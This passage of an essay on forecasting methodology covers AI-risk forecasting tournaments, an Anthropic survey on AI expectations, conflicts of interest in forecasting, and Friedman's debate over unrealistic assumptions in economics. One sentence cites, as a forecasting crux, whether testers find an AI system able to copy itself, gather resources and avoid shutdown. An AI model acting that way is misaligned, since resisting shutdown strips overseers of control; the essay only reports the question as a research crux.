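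The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, partly in response to events rather than arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

### What explained the gap

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding. They also mostly agreed about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group an 88 percent chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100.

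The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about what would happen next and how fast. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450 (both medians). Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40 percent, and the skeptics 30 percent, to at least one of a set of very bad outcomes, which included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a steep fall in well-being.

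Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned. Much of the rest seemed to come from different starting points. Skeptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

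These starting points are not moral values, but they also aren't the kind of predictions that Friedman expected evidence to settle. People who differ over whether to reason from slow economic change or from the fate of the mammoth will interpret the same new fact differently. The project did not measure participants' political or moral preferences, so we can't tell whether those preferences influenced their starting points. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that "non-epistemic factors" played a part. They also found that each group's beliefs depended heavily on whether its own peers would change theirs, which they attribute more to trust in the peers' judgement than to a wish to fit in.

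One skeptic thought that the factual disagreement hardly mattered for policy, since a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity and a 25 percent chance were both "too damn high". Whether that is right depends on how much worse one thinks it is to ignore a real danger than to take a needless precaution. By the threshold rule from Jeffrey's kind of decision theory, someone who thinks it is a hundred times as bad should act on any risk above about 1 percent, which includes the concerned group's estimate of 20 percent but not the skeptics' 0.12 percent. Someone who puts the ratio at a thousand to one should act on both estimates, and someone who puts it at three to one should act on neither. The choice of forecast therefore changes the policy only for people whose ratio lies between 4 and roughly 830, because everyone else's values lead them to the same policy on either forecast.

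### Later rounds

The collaboration grew out of a larger 2022 tournament with 169 participants. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found superforecasters and domain experts equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The accuracy scores don't show why, but the overestimates of climate technology look like wishful thinking. The underestimates of AI progress could be wishful thinking too, if the forecasters were afraid of AI, or they could come from a habit of expecting slow change.

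Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed the institute's regular panel and found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' claims about imminent superintelligence. Salesmanship may explain the difference, but people who profit from a forecast may still be right, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI progress.

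New events have changed the panel's views more than argument changed those of the 2023 group. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The scale measures AI's importance rather than its danger, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the two camps on extinction are converging.

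### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

The clearest recent gap between insiders and outsiders comes from a survey by Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 percent of American workers.

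According to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel in August 2026 and weighted the sample to match the population, while 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Adults could answer "don't know", but employees could only skip a question. Between 12 and 21 percent of adults chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded those answers. This difference can't explain the result. Even if 21 percent of adults had answered "don't know" on the Nobel question, counting them all as yes would have raised the adults' figure to only about 52 percent.

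The groups broadly agreed about what AI can already do and drew similar conclusions from their expectations. In both, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore conclude that the groups disagree about what AI will be able to do, and they suggest that the groups have had different experiences of AI. But at least three explanations for this disagreement fit the data.

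Anthropic's staff may have evidence that most people lack, because they see how much work AI does at the company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees there. They also report that 59 percent of staff, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work, said that a task well suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it.

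Alternatively, people may have joined Anthropic because they already had these expectations. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company was founded on the fear that AI could end humanity, and somebody who thought AI was a passing fashion would be unlikely to apply. In that case the survey results reflect who gets hired and don't show that working at Anthropic causes these expectations.

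The last explanation is self-interest. Employees with shares gain if AI turns out to be as capable as they predict, and even those without shares have a motive to believe their work is important. Nolan describes a workforce of effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls", and the company went public in November, three months after the poll.

Agreement about today's models doesn't show which explanation is right. It suggests that staff aren't just enthusiastic about everything, since they would then have overrated today's models too. But desirability bias can affect forecasts more than judgments about today's models, because people can't yet check forecasts. The agreement is also weak evidence against the first explanation, because staff who knew more about AI might be expected to judge today's models differently as well. They may instead know more about how fast AI is improving.

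A different design could separate these explanations. Anthropic could survey applicants before they start, and again a year later, to see how much of the difference they brought with them. It could also compare employees who have similar jobs but different-sized shareholdings, or survey former employees who have sold their shares. Scoring the forecasts in 2030 would show who was right, but not whether they were right because of inside knowledge or because their hopes happened to come true.

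### Disclosure, independence and markets

If we often can't tell whether a forecast is biased, we need safeguards that don't depend on detecting bias. The easiest is to disclose who funded the work. Sarma and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who contributed problems found out only on the day OpenAI announced how well its o3 model had done on them. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians consider OpenAI's role when deciding whether to contribute, and readers when deciding how much to trust the score.

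Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire, however. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, advisers looked closely at a jar of coins and suggested a value to another person, who had to guess what it was worth. Advisers whose pay depended on the other person's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the other person guessed high suggested about $20, and those who also had to disclose this incentive suggested about $24. The people they advised did not discount the advice nearly enough. Some advisers may have felt that the warning gave them permission to exaggerate.

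Removing a conflict of interest is better than disclosing it. The best evidence that financial interests bias results comes from medicine, where a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies paid for by the maker of a drug or device reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But they also say that AI companies are best placed to track how much of their own research AI is doing, which they consider the most important warning sign of rapid progress. Independent forecasters would therefore have less information. They may also be less independent than they appear, since they share friends and incentives with AI companies and can make the same mistakes. The RAND review openly states that models from OpenAI, Google and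 Anthropic did most of the drafting, under human direction and with human fact-checking. This is not evidence of bias, but it is an odd choice for a review that calls for independence from AI companies.

Structured disagreement only needs people with opposite leanings to check each other's work, so nobody has to be disinterested. Agreement is the wrong measure of its success. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of researchers looking back on their own adversarial collaborations in various fields said that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. The 2023 project changed opinions very little, but it showed that the two camps expected similar technology and disagreed about its speed and consequences. Officials can use that finding even if neither side ever changes its mind.

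Traders in prediction markets tend to lose money when they let wishful thinking guide their bets. In a market on the 1988 US presidential election at the University of Iowa, traders tended to buy shares in the candidate they supported. The price was still accurate because a smaller group of less partisan traders bought and sold whenever it drifted. This correction works poorly for distant or catastrophic events. With interest rates at 4 percent, a contract that pays $1 in 20 years if AGI has arrived by then is worth about 23 cents today to someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent. Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so a trader who expects it has no reason to push the price up.

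### Leaving the values to officials

Governments often try to avoid the problem by having analysts predict the likely results of each policy and letting officials who answer to voters decide which result is best. Sarma and colleagues explicitly adopt this division of labour. Their report makes eight recommendations, but they write that it "does not prescribe which values to prioritize or which options to pursue".

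Most of these recommendations are compatible with the promise. Advice to fund independent tests, or to combine several forecasting methods, tells readers how to get better forecasts if they want them. John Neville Keynes would have called that an art, not a normative science. But one recommendation includes the sentence "Innovation investments should proceed continuously regardless of timeline beliefs." A person who thinks AGI is three years away and probably lethal could accept every forecast in the report and still want such investment to stop. Recommending that it continue therefore depends on values that the report has not stated.

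The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has much more practice at separating analysis from policy choices. Its principles require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", and it usually says that it informs policy without prescribing it. When this works well, politicians choose a goal and scientists report what reaching it would require. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and invited the panel to study what that would involve. The panel replied in 2018 that, to stay within that limit with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

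The rule has also been used to suppress facts. Governments approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. In Berlin in 2014, some objected to figures showing how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income, and the figures were removed from the summary. They were accurate, but they bore on who ought to cut emissions.

Caution can also bias forecasts. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because models could not yet handle it. The report said so, but many readers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they fear being called alarmist more than complacent. Their evidence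 is a set of cases rather than a full count, but a panel whose members all try to look neutral could well share a bias toward understatement.

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown have argued that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can't follow its own rule of staying neutral about policy and still be as relevant to policy as it wants. To be useful, an adviser has to decide which harms to count and how to add them up. Suppose a report gives the cost of warming as a percentage of world income. A flood that takes $1,000 from a family in Bangladesh then counts as much as one that takes $1,000 from a family in Switzerland, though the Bangladeshi family may lose its home while the Swiss family only misses a holiday. Giving the two losses equal weight is a value judgement, just as giving more weight to the poorer family's loss would be.

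Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the panel's work on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch proposed a way to keep most of the division. Scientists would act as mapmakers, laying out several routes with the costs, side effects and value assumptions of each, and governments would choose among them. For a proposal to delay the most powerful AI systems, a forecaster could separately estimate how many people might die of diseases that AI would have cured sooner and how far the delay would lower the risk of catastrophe. Combining the two into a single "net benefit" figure would hide how the forecaster weighed one against the other.

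Havstad and Brown reply that scientists make too many value-laden choices for anyone to map them all. They are probably right about the small ones, such as how to classify the ambiguous rat-liver slides in Douglas's example. The large ones are easier to find. The RAND team could have noticed the value judgment in its sentence about innovation spending by asking someone who favours a pause to read the draft.

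## Does it matter if a theory's assumptions are false, so long as it predicts well?

A critic who reads a draft for hidden value judgements will often notice false assumptions too. Friedman thought complaints about false assumptions were mostly beside the point. In the 1940s, economists argued over whether businessmen really compare marginal cost with marginal revenue. Friedman thought they had neglected the question that mattered, whether firms behaved in the market as the theory predicted. His reasoning has persuaded many economists but few philosophers.

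### Explaining much by little

Friedman's argument goes roughly like this:

1. The goal of a science is to predict things that nobody has yet observed.
2. An important theory explains much by little. It picks out a few factors that matter and ignores everything else about the situation.
3. A theory that ignores most of a situation is false as a description of it.
4. So the assumptions of an important theory are descriptively false.
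5. What matters is whether they are close enough to the truth for the purpose in hand, and we can find that out only by seeing whether the theory predicts accurately.
6. Therefore nobody can test a theory by checking its assumptions separately from its predictions.

Friedman stated the fourth step as "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, calls this the most discussed sentence in the essay. Friedman conceded in a footnote that unrealistic assumptions don't guarantee an important theory, so the sentence isn't advice to make things up. Mäki, whom Hoyningen-Huene quotes, gives the example of a theory in which air pressure is infinite or businessmen try to maximise their losses. Both assumptions are further from the truth than the usual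 ones, and nobody would think a theory better for making them.

Friedman defended the fifth step against critics who don't ask a theory to include everything, only to be more realistic. He asked why it is more unrealistic to ignore a businessman's costs than the colour of his eyes. The obvious answer is that costs make more difference to what a businessman does, and Friedman held that we can learn this only by seeing how much our predictions improve when we take each factor into account. He was right that we learn it from experience, but we needn't learn it by testing the theory in question. We already know enough about people and eyes to leave the traders' eye colour out of a model of the wheat market, even though nobody has run the model with and without it.

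Friedman judged a theory only by how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. The theory of the firm is meant to explain prices and quantities, so he thought that surveys in which businessmen deny calculating marginal cost did not test it. He compared using them to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives.

### Balls, leaves, billiards and firms

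Friedman's main example from physics is the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. By this formula, a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof lands after two seconds, and air resistance would delay a real baseball by only a few hundredths of a second. Friedman thought it foolish to ask whether the air pressure at sea level, about 15 pounds per square inch, is close enough to zero in itself, because it is close enough for the ball but not for a feather.

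Thinner air doesn't always make the formula more accurate. For a ball falling from 30,000 feet to 20,000 feet, the formula gives 25 seconds and a final speed of about 545 miles an hour. Air pressure at that height is much lower than at sea level, but air resistance would still keep a baseball below about 160 miles an hour, so the fall would take about twice as long.

Friedman concluded that we learn where the assumption of a vacuum is good enough by seeing where the formula works, not the other way round. People may well have first learned it this way, but a physicist today can calculate air resistance from an object's weight, shape and speed, and so predict that a new object will fall slowly before anyone drops it. Friedman knew about the more general theory behind such calculations and remarked that the added accuracy isn't always worth the extra effort. He didn't discuss how this theory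 weakens his conclusion by letting physicists use facts about the assumption to predict where the formula will fail.

His next example is the leaves on a tree. Suppose leaves take up positions as if each wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves will usually be denser on the south side of a tree, but less so where something shades that side. Leaves know no physics, but the hypothesis requires only that they end up where they would if they did. Predicting behaviour by supposing a process that need not take place is called as-if reasoning.

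Friedman admitted that he preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow where sunlight reaches them. His reason was that it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests, not that its assumptions are more realistic. But the two explanations also predict different things about the same tree. If someone turns a potted tree around, leaves that could move instantly would be on the new sunny side at once, while real leaves would take weeks to grow there. The as-if hypothesis works only for trees that have had time to adjust, and we know this because we know how leaves grow.

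Friedman took his third example from earlier work with the statistician Leonard Savage. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he were working out the angles from complicated formulas, though if asked how he does it, he may say that he just figures it out. We trust the prediction because a player who couldn't get much the same result as the formulas wouldn't be an expert.

Friedman argued the same way about firms. Managers may set prices by habit or even by chance. Firms whose choices happen to bring high returns have money to expand, while the rest lose money and can survive only with outside help. An economist can therefore predict what the surviving firms will do by assuming that they maximise their expected returns. Friedman thought the countless times economists had used this hypothesis without contradiction were even better evidence for it, though he conceded that this record was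 very hard to document.

*A Tale of Two Classics* looks at these examples from the standpoint of evolutionary biology and traces each to a past process of selection. Leaves are a product of genetic evolution, a billiard player's skill comes from countless hours of practice, and competition has removed the firms that did worse. This is a good defence of as-if reasoning, but only for conditions like those in which the selection took place. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, as if they knew where the sea was. On a dark beach this takes them to the water, but on a beach with hotels the lights can lead them inland.

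Selection among firms may also be too weak to support Friedman's argument. The economist Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that selection works only if firms stick to the habits that made them successful. If managers chose at random each month, last month's most profitable firm would be no more likely than any other to choose well this month. And a firm can survive without maximising anything, as long as its rivals do no better.

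### Was Friedman an instrumentalist?

Friedman never said which of several possible philosophies he held. He decided early on not to reply to critics of the essay. When he reread it about fifty years later, he found its claims "basically right".

Most readers have taken Milton Friedman for an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories as tools for prediction without asking whether they are true. Lawrence Boland argued in 1979 that Friedman's essay is consistent on this reading and that every critic had misunderstood it. Hoyningen-Huene objects that an instrumentalist, who judges theories only by their predictions, would have no reason to say that important theories have unrealistic assumptions.

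Mäki has tried to rewrite Friedman's essay as a realist work, in which theories succeed by identifying real causes. On this view, a physicist who assumes zero air pressure is really claiming that air has a negligible effect on a ball dropped from a roof, which is true. Some of the text supports him, such as Friedman's statement that appearances are deceptive and that science can reveal "a more fundamental and relatively simple structure" behind them. But the example of leaves that seek sunlight is hard to read this way, because the leaves' supposed calculations don't cause anything, and Mäki omits such cases from his version.

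Hoyningen-Huene's own reading starts from the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", deliberately one-sided concepts that match nothing in the world exactly. Friedman attended the economist Frank Knight's seminar on Weber at the University of Chicago in the mid-1930s, and his essay uses Weber's term. Two ideal types are the monopolist and the perfectly competitive firm, which can sell as much as it likes at the market price but nothing above it. Real firms are mixtures of these types, and economists have to judge which type suits a particular problem.

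Hoyningen-Huene also noticed that Friedman's false assumptions are of two kinds. With the falling ball, the physicist keeps a real cause, gravity, and leaves out the others. Adding air resistance back in makes the description more accurate. With the billiard player, Friedman replaces the real cause, whatever goes on in the player's head, with a different one that has the same effect. A series of small corrections would not turn this replacement into the real cause. Physicists also make such replacements, for instance when they treat an atomic nucleus, which consists of separate particles, as a drop of liquid.

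This distinction is more useful for judging forecasts than how we classify Friedman. Someone who drops a cause needs to know that its effect is small, while someone who replaces a cause needs a reason to expect the replacement to keep having the same effect. For billiard players that reason is a history of practice, and for firms it is a history of competition. That reason no longer applies if conditions change faster than players can learn or bad firms can fail.

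### Samuelson's logic

Paul Samuelson, who also disagreed with Friedman about politics, named Friedman's position the "F-Twist" and attacked it in 1963 with a logical argument. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) sets out the argument using B for the theory, A for its assumptions, and C for the complete set of its consequences. The assumptions are a compact way of stating the theory, and the consequences include the theory itself, since every statement follows from itself. A, B and C are therefore logically equivalent, so if an assumption is false, at least one consequence is false too.

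Friedman could accept all of this. Assuming that a ball dropped from a roof falls in a vacuum implies that it will fall 16 feet in the first second, which is almost exactly right. The same assumption implies that a barometer on the roof would read zero, which is false, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when the ball will land. False premises can have true conclusions, and Friedman required true conclusions only about a limited class of phenomena.

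Samuelson answered that economists should then keep only the part of the theory that corresponds to the true consequences. For the ball, this would mean using the formula without mentioning a vacuum, and Friedman says that physicists can do that. But he had a practical reason for sometimes keeping the false assumption. We could replace the leaf hypothesis with a list of rules, one for a tree alone in a level field, another for a tree in a forest on a northern slope, and so on. The false statement that leaves seek sunlight summarises the list and also applies to trees that aren't on it.

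Samuelson's logic matters most for those other trees. Anyone who applies the summary to a new case is deriving a new consequence from a false statement, and that consequence may be false even if the summary got the old cases right. A false statement can have both true and false consequences.

Stanley Wong, another economist, argued in 1973 that both men had left out explaining why things happen. Samuelson wanted a theory to be equivalent to its consequences, but such a theory only restates them. A theory that is just a tool for prediction doesn't have to explain anything.

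### Nagel's distinctions

Nagel, in the same symposium as Samuelson, distinguished three kinds of unrealistic assumption and accepted Friedman's argument for two of them, the incomplete and the ideal. Physics has many laws about vacuums and frictionless surfaces, and physicists apply these laws to ordinary objects by adding claims about how far the objects depart from the ideal. The dispute is therefore about the third kind, assumptions that are simply false.

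The best defense of Friedman is that as-if assumptions aren't claims. An economist who supposes that firms solve equations isn't asserting that they do, and so isn't asserting anything false. Hoyningen-Huene thinks this is why Friedman often put the word "assumptions" in quotation marks.

Nagel thought Friedman faced an awkward choice. If theories are only tools, false assumptions need no defence, since a tool can't be false. If theories also explain events by describing the mechanism behind them, as Friedman sometimes implied, that description has to be at least roughly right. Friedman could reply that a rough description is often enough, but he would then have to accept evidence about the mechanism as evidence about the theory.

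### Has anyone observed a firm maximising its profit?

Friedman and most of his critics took for granted that economists can check a theory's predictions more easily than its assumptions. Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on how organisations make decisions, disagreed at the symposium. He divided the theory of the firm into three claims: businessmen want to maximise profits, they can work out how to do so, and market prices and quantities are at the levels that maximise profits. Friedman had argued that the third claim could be true even if the first two were false.

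Simon pointed out that nobody had ever observed whether market prices maximise firms' profits. To check this, an economist would have to work out which price maximises a firm's profit, and is no more able to do that than the firm is. Simon concluded that any reason to believe the claim about markets must come from true claims about businessmen, and there was a great deal of evidence that businessmen can't do the calculations.

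A Friedmanite would say that economists can test the theory indirectly, by checking its predictions. If the government raises the tax on cigarettes, for example, the theory implies that the price will rise and sales will fall. But it's easy to be right about the direction of a change. Gary Becker, a student of Friedman's, showed in 1962 that even shoppers who choose at random will tend to buy less of something when its price rises. Suppose a shopper has $10 and buys a random amount of apples, from none to $10 worth. At $1 a pound the average purchase is 5 pounds, and at $2 a pound it is 2.5 pounds. Becker's result helps Friedman, because the prediction doesn't depend on shoppers being rational. But it also means that economists learn nothing about whether shoppers are maximising anything when the prediction comes true.

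Simon wanted to replace Friedman's view with a principle he called "continuity of approximation", according to which a theory's conclusions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. On this view, Galileo's law works because air has little effect on a heavy ball, and scientists accept false assumptions only because they can't calculate everything.

But some assumptions must be much closer to the truth than others. Peter Diamond published a model in 1971 in which shops charge no more than their costs if shoppers can compare prices for free. If each comparison costs shoppers even a cent, every shop charges as much as a monopolist would. An economist who assumed that comparisons were free would therefore get the prices completely wrong because of a one-cent error.

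### Looking under the hood

*Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* repeats a reconstruction of Friedman's argument by Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics. The argument is that a good hypothesis predicts the phenomena it is supposed to explain, so the only test of a hypothesis is whether it predicts them, which makes any other facts about it irrelevant, including whether its assumptions are realistic. Hausman granted for the sake of argument that economists should care only about predicting the phenomena a theory is for, but he still thought Friedman's conclusion didn't follow.

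Hausman then applied the same reasoning to a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but driving it isn't the only way to test it. What a mechanic finds under the hood is also relevant, because a road test is only a small sample of how the car will perform. If buyers could test all of the car's future performance, they would have no reason to open the hood. Likewise, nobody would need to examine a theory's assumptions after checking all its predictions, but people use theories to predict what will happen in cases they haven't seen yet.

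He granted that the more we know about a car's performance, the less we need a mechanic. A buyer can worry less about the engine of a friend's old Mustang if it has run without trouble for seven years. Some faults also don't matter for the buyer's purposes, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska. Inspecting a theory's assumptions is most valuable when we want to use the theory in new circumstances or repair it after a failed prediction.

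A defender of Friedman can reply that mechanics are useful only because they have seen many engines and know which faults lead to breakdowns. A buyer who knows nothing about cars might see rust, oil and a frayed belt without knowing which to worry about. People who list the false assumptions of economics are often in that position, and Friedman was right to demand evidence that a different theory would predict better. But a defender who makes this reply concedes that experience with other engines is evidence about the one being inspected, which refutes the claim that only the road test counts.

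Friedman himself relied on such evidence when he wrote about the cigarette industry. He expected economists to get broadly correct results about a permanent increase in the cigarette tax if they treated the manufacturers as perfect competitors making the same product. But he said the same assumption would have misled them about price controls during the Second World War. The manufacturers' costs must have risen while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but output rose substantially. Friedman attributed this to each firm's wish to protect its market share and brand, and to a tax on excess profits that passed much of the cost to the government.

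He added that economists would "doubtless" have recognised this before the event, but he didn't explain how. They could not have learned it from a failed prediction, because no prediction had failed yet. They could have noticed that cigarettes are not identical products, and that a firm with a brand to protect has a reason to keep shops supplied even when it doesn't pay. But they would have had to check whether the theory's assumptions were true to notice this.

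### When the rules change

By the 1970s, governments were using large models of the economy, with coefficients that economists had estimated from past data. Some of these models predicted quite well over short periods, but Robert Lucas argued in a 1976 paper that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. What people do depends on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy can change the behaviour that the coefficients summarise.

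Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

> u = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

Unemployment is then below 5 percent only when inflation is higher than people expected. For years the government has aimed at inflation of 2 percent, and although the actual figure has varied by accident, everyone expects 2 percent. An economist who ignores expectations will find that the data fit a simpler formula:

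> u = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

It fits perfectly, and it will keep predicting unemployment as long as the policy lasts. A government that wants 2 percent unemployment might then aim for 8 percent inflation. At first the plan works, but once people expect 8 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 8.

No amount of data from the old policy could have exposed the mistake, because the two formulas give identical predictions whenever people expect 2 percent. An economist could have found it only by questioning the assumption that people would go on expecting 2 percent no matter what the government did.

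Friedman, whose 1953 essay held that a theory should be judged by its predictions, argued in a 1967 lecture that the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear once people came to expect higher inflation. The economist Edmund Phelps reached the same conclusion independently. Between 1969 and 1975, US unemployment rose from 3.5 to 8.5 percent and inflation rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. A defender of the essay can say that these events decided the matter, as Friedman's method requires. But governments had to choose a policy before the 1970s, when a good reason to distrust the trade-off was that it assumed people would never learn to expect inflation.

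Lucas's argument requires only that whatever an economist treats as fixed stays fixed when the policy changes. The other assumptions can be unrealistic. His own models assumed that people use all the available information and make no systematic mistakes, and he thought that insisting on realism made models less useful.

Some economists think Lucas's followers have exaggerated the danger of relying on old coefficients after a policy change. In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the papers that cited Lucas's article and found very little evidence that the problem had mattered in practice. Old coefficients may be safe enough for a central bank that moves its interest rate by a quarter of a point, but they are less safe when a change is so large or lasting that people have good reason to rethink their plans.

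### Forecasting without a record

Friedman accepted that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many others do too. Take the formulas

> y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

Both formulas give 0, 1, 2 and 3 for years 0 to 3, but for year 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 28. Friedman thought scientists should choose between such alternatives partly by simplicity, and here most people would choose the first formula. But simplicity isn't always a good guide, since the simpler formula was the one that failed in the inflation example.

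People who build machine learning systems have the same problem when a system receives inputs unlike its training data. *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that they may reject a polynomial, such as the second formula, because of how it behaves far from the data. They can do this before it makes a bad prediction, because they know what kind of formula it is.

Evidence about assumptions can also help a forecaster choose between theories of society. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two theories a 50 percent chance of being right. The theories disagree about what will happen next, but they have predicted the past equally well, so even a long record doesn't favor either one. If the forecaster then learns a fact about the underlying process that is nine times as likely under one theory as under the other, the probability of that theory rises to 90 percent. When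 conditions are unprecedented, forecasters may have little other evidence to use.

Forecasts of an economy with AGI are an extreme case. Over the last two centuries, wages have mostly risen as firms bought more machines, and a formula based on that history would predict that more machines will raise wages further. But those machines needed people to run them. If AI systems can run themselves, the effect on wages depends on how easily AI labour can replace human labour, and we can't learn that from the old data on wages and machines.

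A Friedmanite could reply with Friedman's own point that people may have to judge a theory before any satisfactory test is possible, and must then rely on whatever inadequate evidence they have. Friedman also allowed that assumptions can provide indirect evidence, by suggesting other implications that can be checked now or by connecting the theory to related theories that have already succeeded. Hanson could argue on these grounds that supply and demand has worked in many different societies and so deserves some trust in a society of ems. Friedman held that the strength of such evidence depends on how closely related the old and new phenomena are.

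The Friedmanite could also warn against realism for its own sake. Forecasters who have no record to check their model against may keep adding detail to make it look realistic, without knowing which details matter. The added detail could easily make the model's predictions worse.

This is good advice, but it doesn't help us decide whether competition among ems would be similar enough to competition among people for the old theory to apply. That depends on why the theory worked before. If it worked because human workers could quit a bad job, for example, we need to know whether ems could. The answer is evidence about whether an assumption is true, though a Friedmanite may call it indirect.

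Friedman expected people from different fields to weigh such evidence differently. His example was the hypothesis that employers in a competitive industry will discriminate significantly by race only if other workers or customers are prejudiced, whatever the employers themselves feel. He thought economists would find this plausible because theories in which employers care only about money had worked well for them on other subjects. Sociologists, who were used to different theories, would want more evidence. He concluded that nobody can weigh evidence with complete objectivity. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project on AI risk had a similar problem, since they had learned to trust different kinds of argument and had no record of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

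## Which false assumptions are harmless, and which decide the answer?

A forecast of an economy with advanced AI can easily contain dozens of false assumptions, more than anyone has time to investigate. Most don't need investigating, but it is hard to find the few that would change the forecast if corrected.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, thought Friedman had gone wrong by treating all assumptions alike. Musgrave distinguished three kinds:

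- A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too little effect on the result to matter.
- A domain assumption limits the theory to cases where the factor is absent.
- A heuristic assumption is a first step that simplifies the work, and the theorist means to relax it later.

### One sentence with three meanings

Suppose a forecaster assumes that employers switch to AI as soon as it is cheaper than people. The assumption is false, because contracts, habits and regulators slow real employers down.

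Suppose a forecast assumes that businesses adopt AI without delay. As a negligibility assumption, this means that delays will hardly affect the answer. That is plausible if the question is whether AI will do most paid work by 2126, since ten years either way probably won't matter, but much less plausible if the question is about 2030. As a domain assumption, it means that the forecast covers only businesses that can switch quickly, such as an online translation service. As a heuristic assumption, it means that the forecaster is ignoring delays for now and will add them to the model later.

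Whether a factor is negligible depends on the situation being modeled and on what somebody wants to know. In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki gives the example of economists who assume that a country has no foreign trade. The assumption is false of both the United States and Finland, but it is less likely to spoil a central banker's inflation forecast in the United States, where trade is a smaller part of the economy. A banker who needs a very accurate forecast may not be able to use the assumption in either country.

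*Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) explains that Musgrave also complained that economists change the role of an assumption without noticing. Our forecaster could easily do this under pressure. Suppose they predict that AI will double national output by 2040, and consider delays negligible. A critic points out that electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories four decades after the first central power stations opened. The forecaster replies that the model was meant only for businesses that can switch quickly. It may be a good model of those businesses, but it no longer supports a prediction about national output. When the critic points this out, the forecaster answers that every model has to start somewhere and that a later version will include delays, but then the prediction for 2040 should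 wait for that version. Both replies are reasonable, but neither supports the original prediction, which the forecaster may go on quoting.

Changing an assumption's role is fine if the conclusion changes too. According to Caamaño Alegre, Newton first treated the planets' pull on one another as negligible. When astronomers' observations became more precise, he treated that assumption as a first step and worked out how the planets disturb one another's orbits.

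### Assumptions made for convenience

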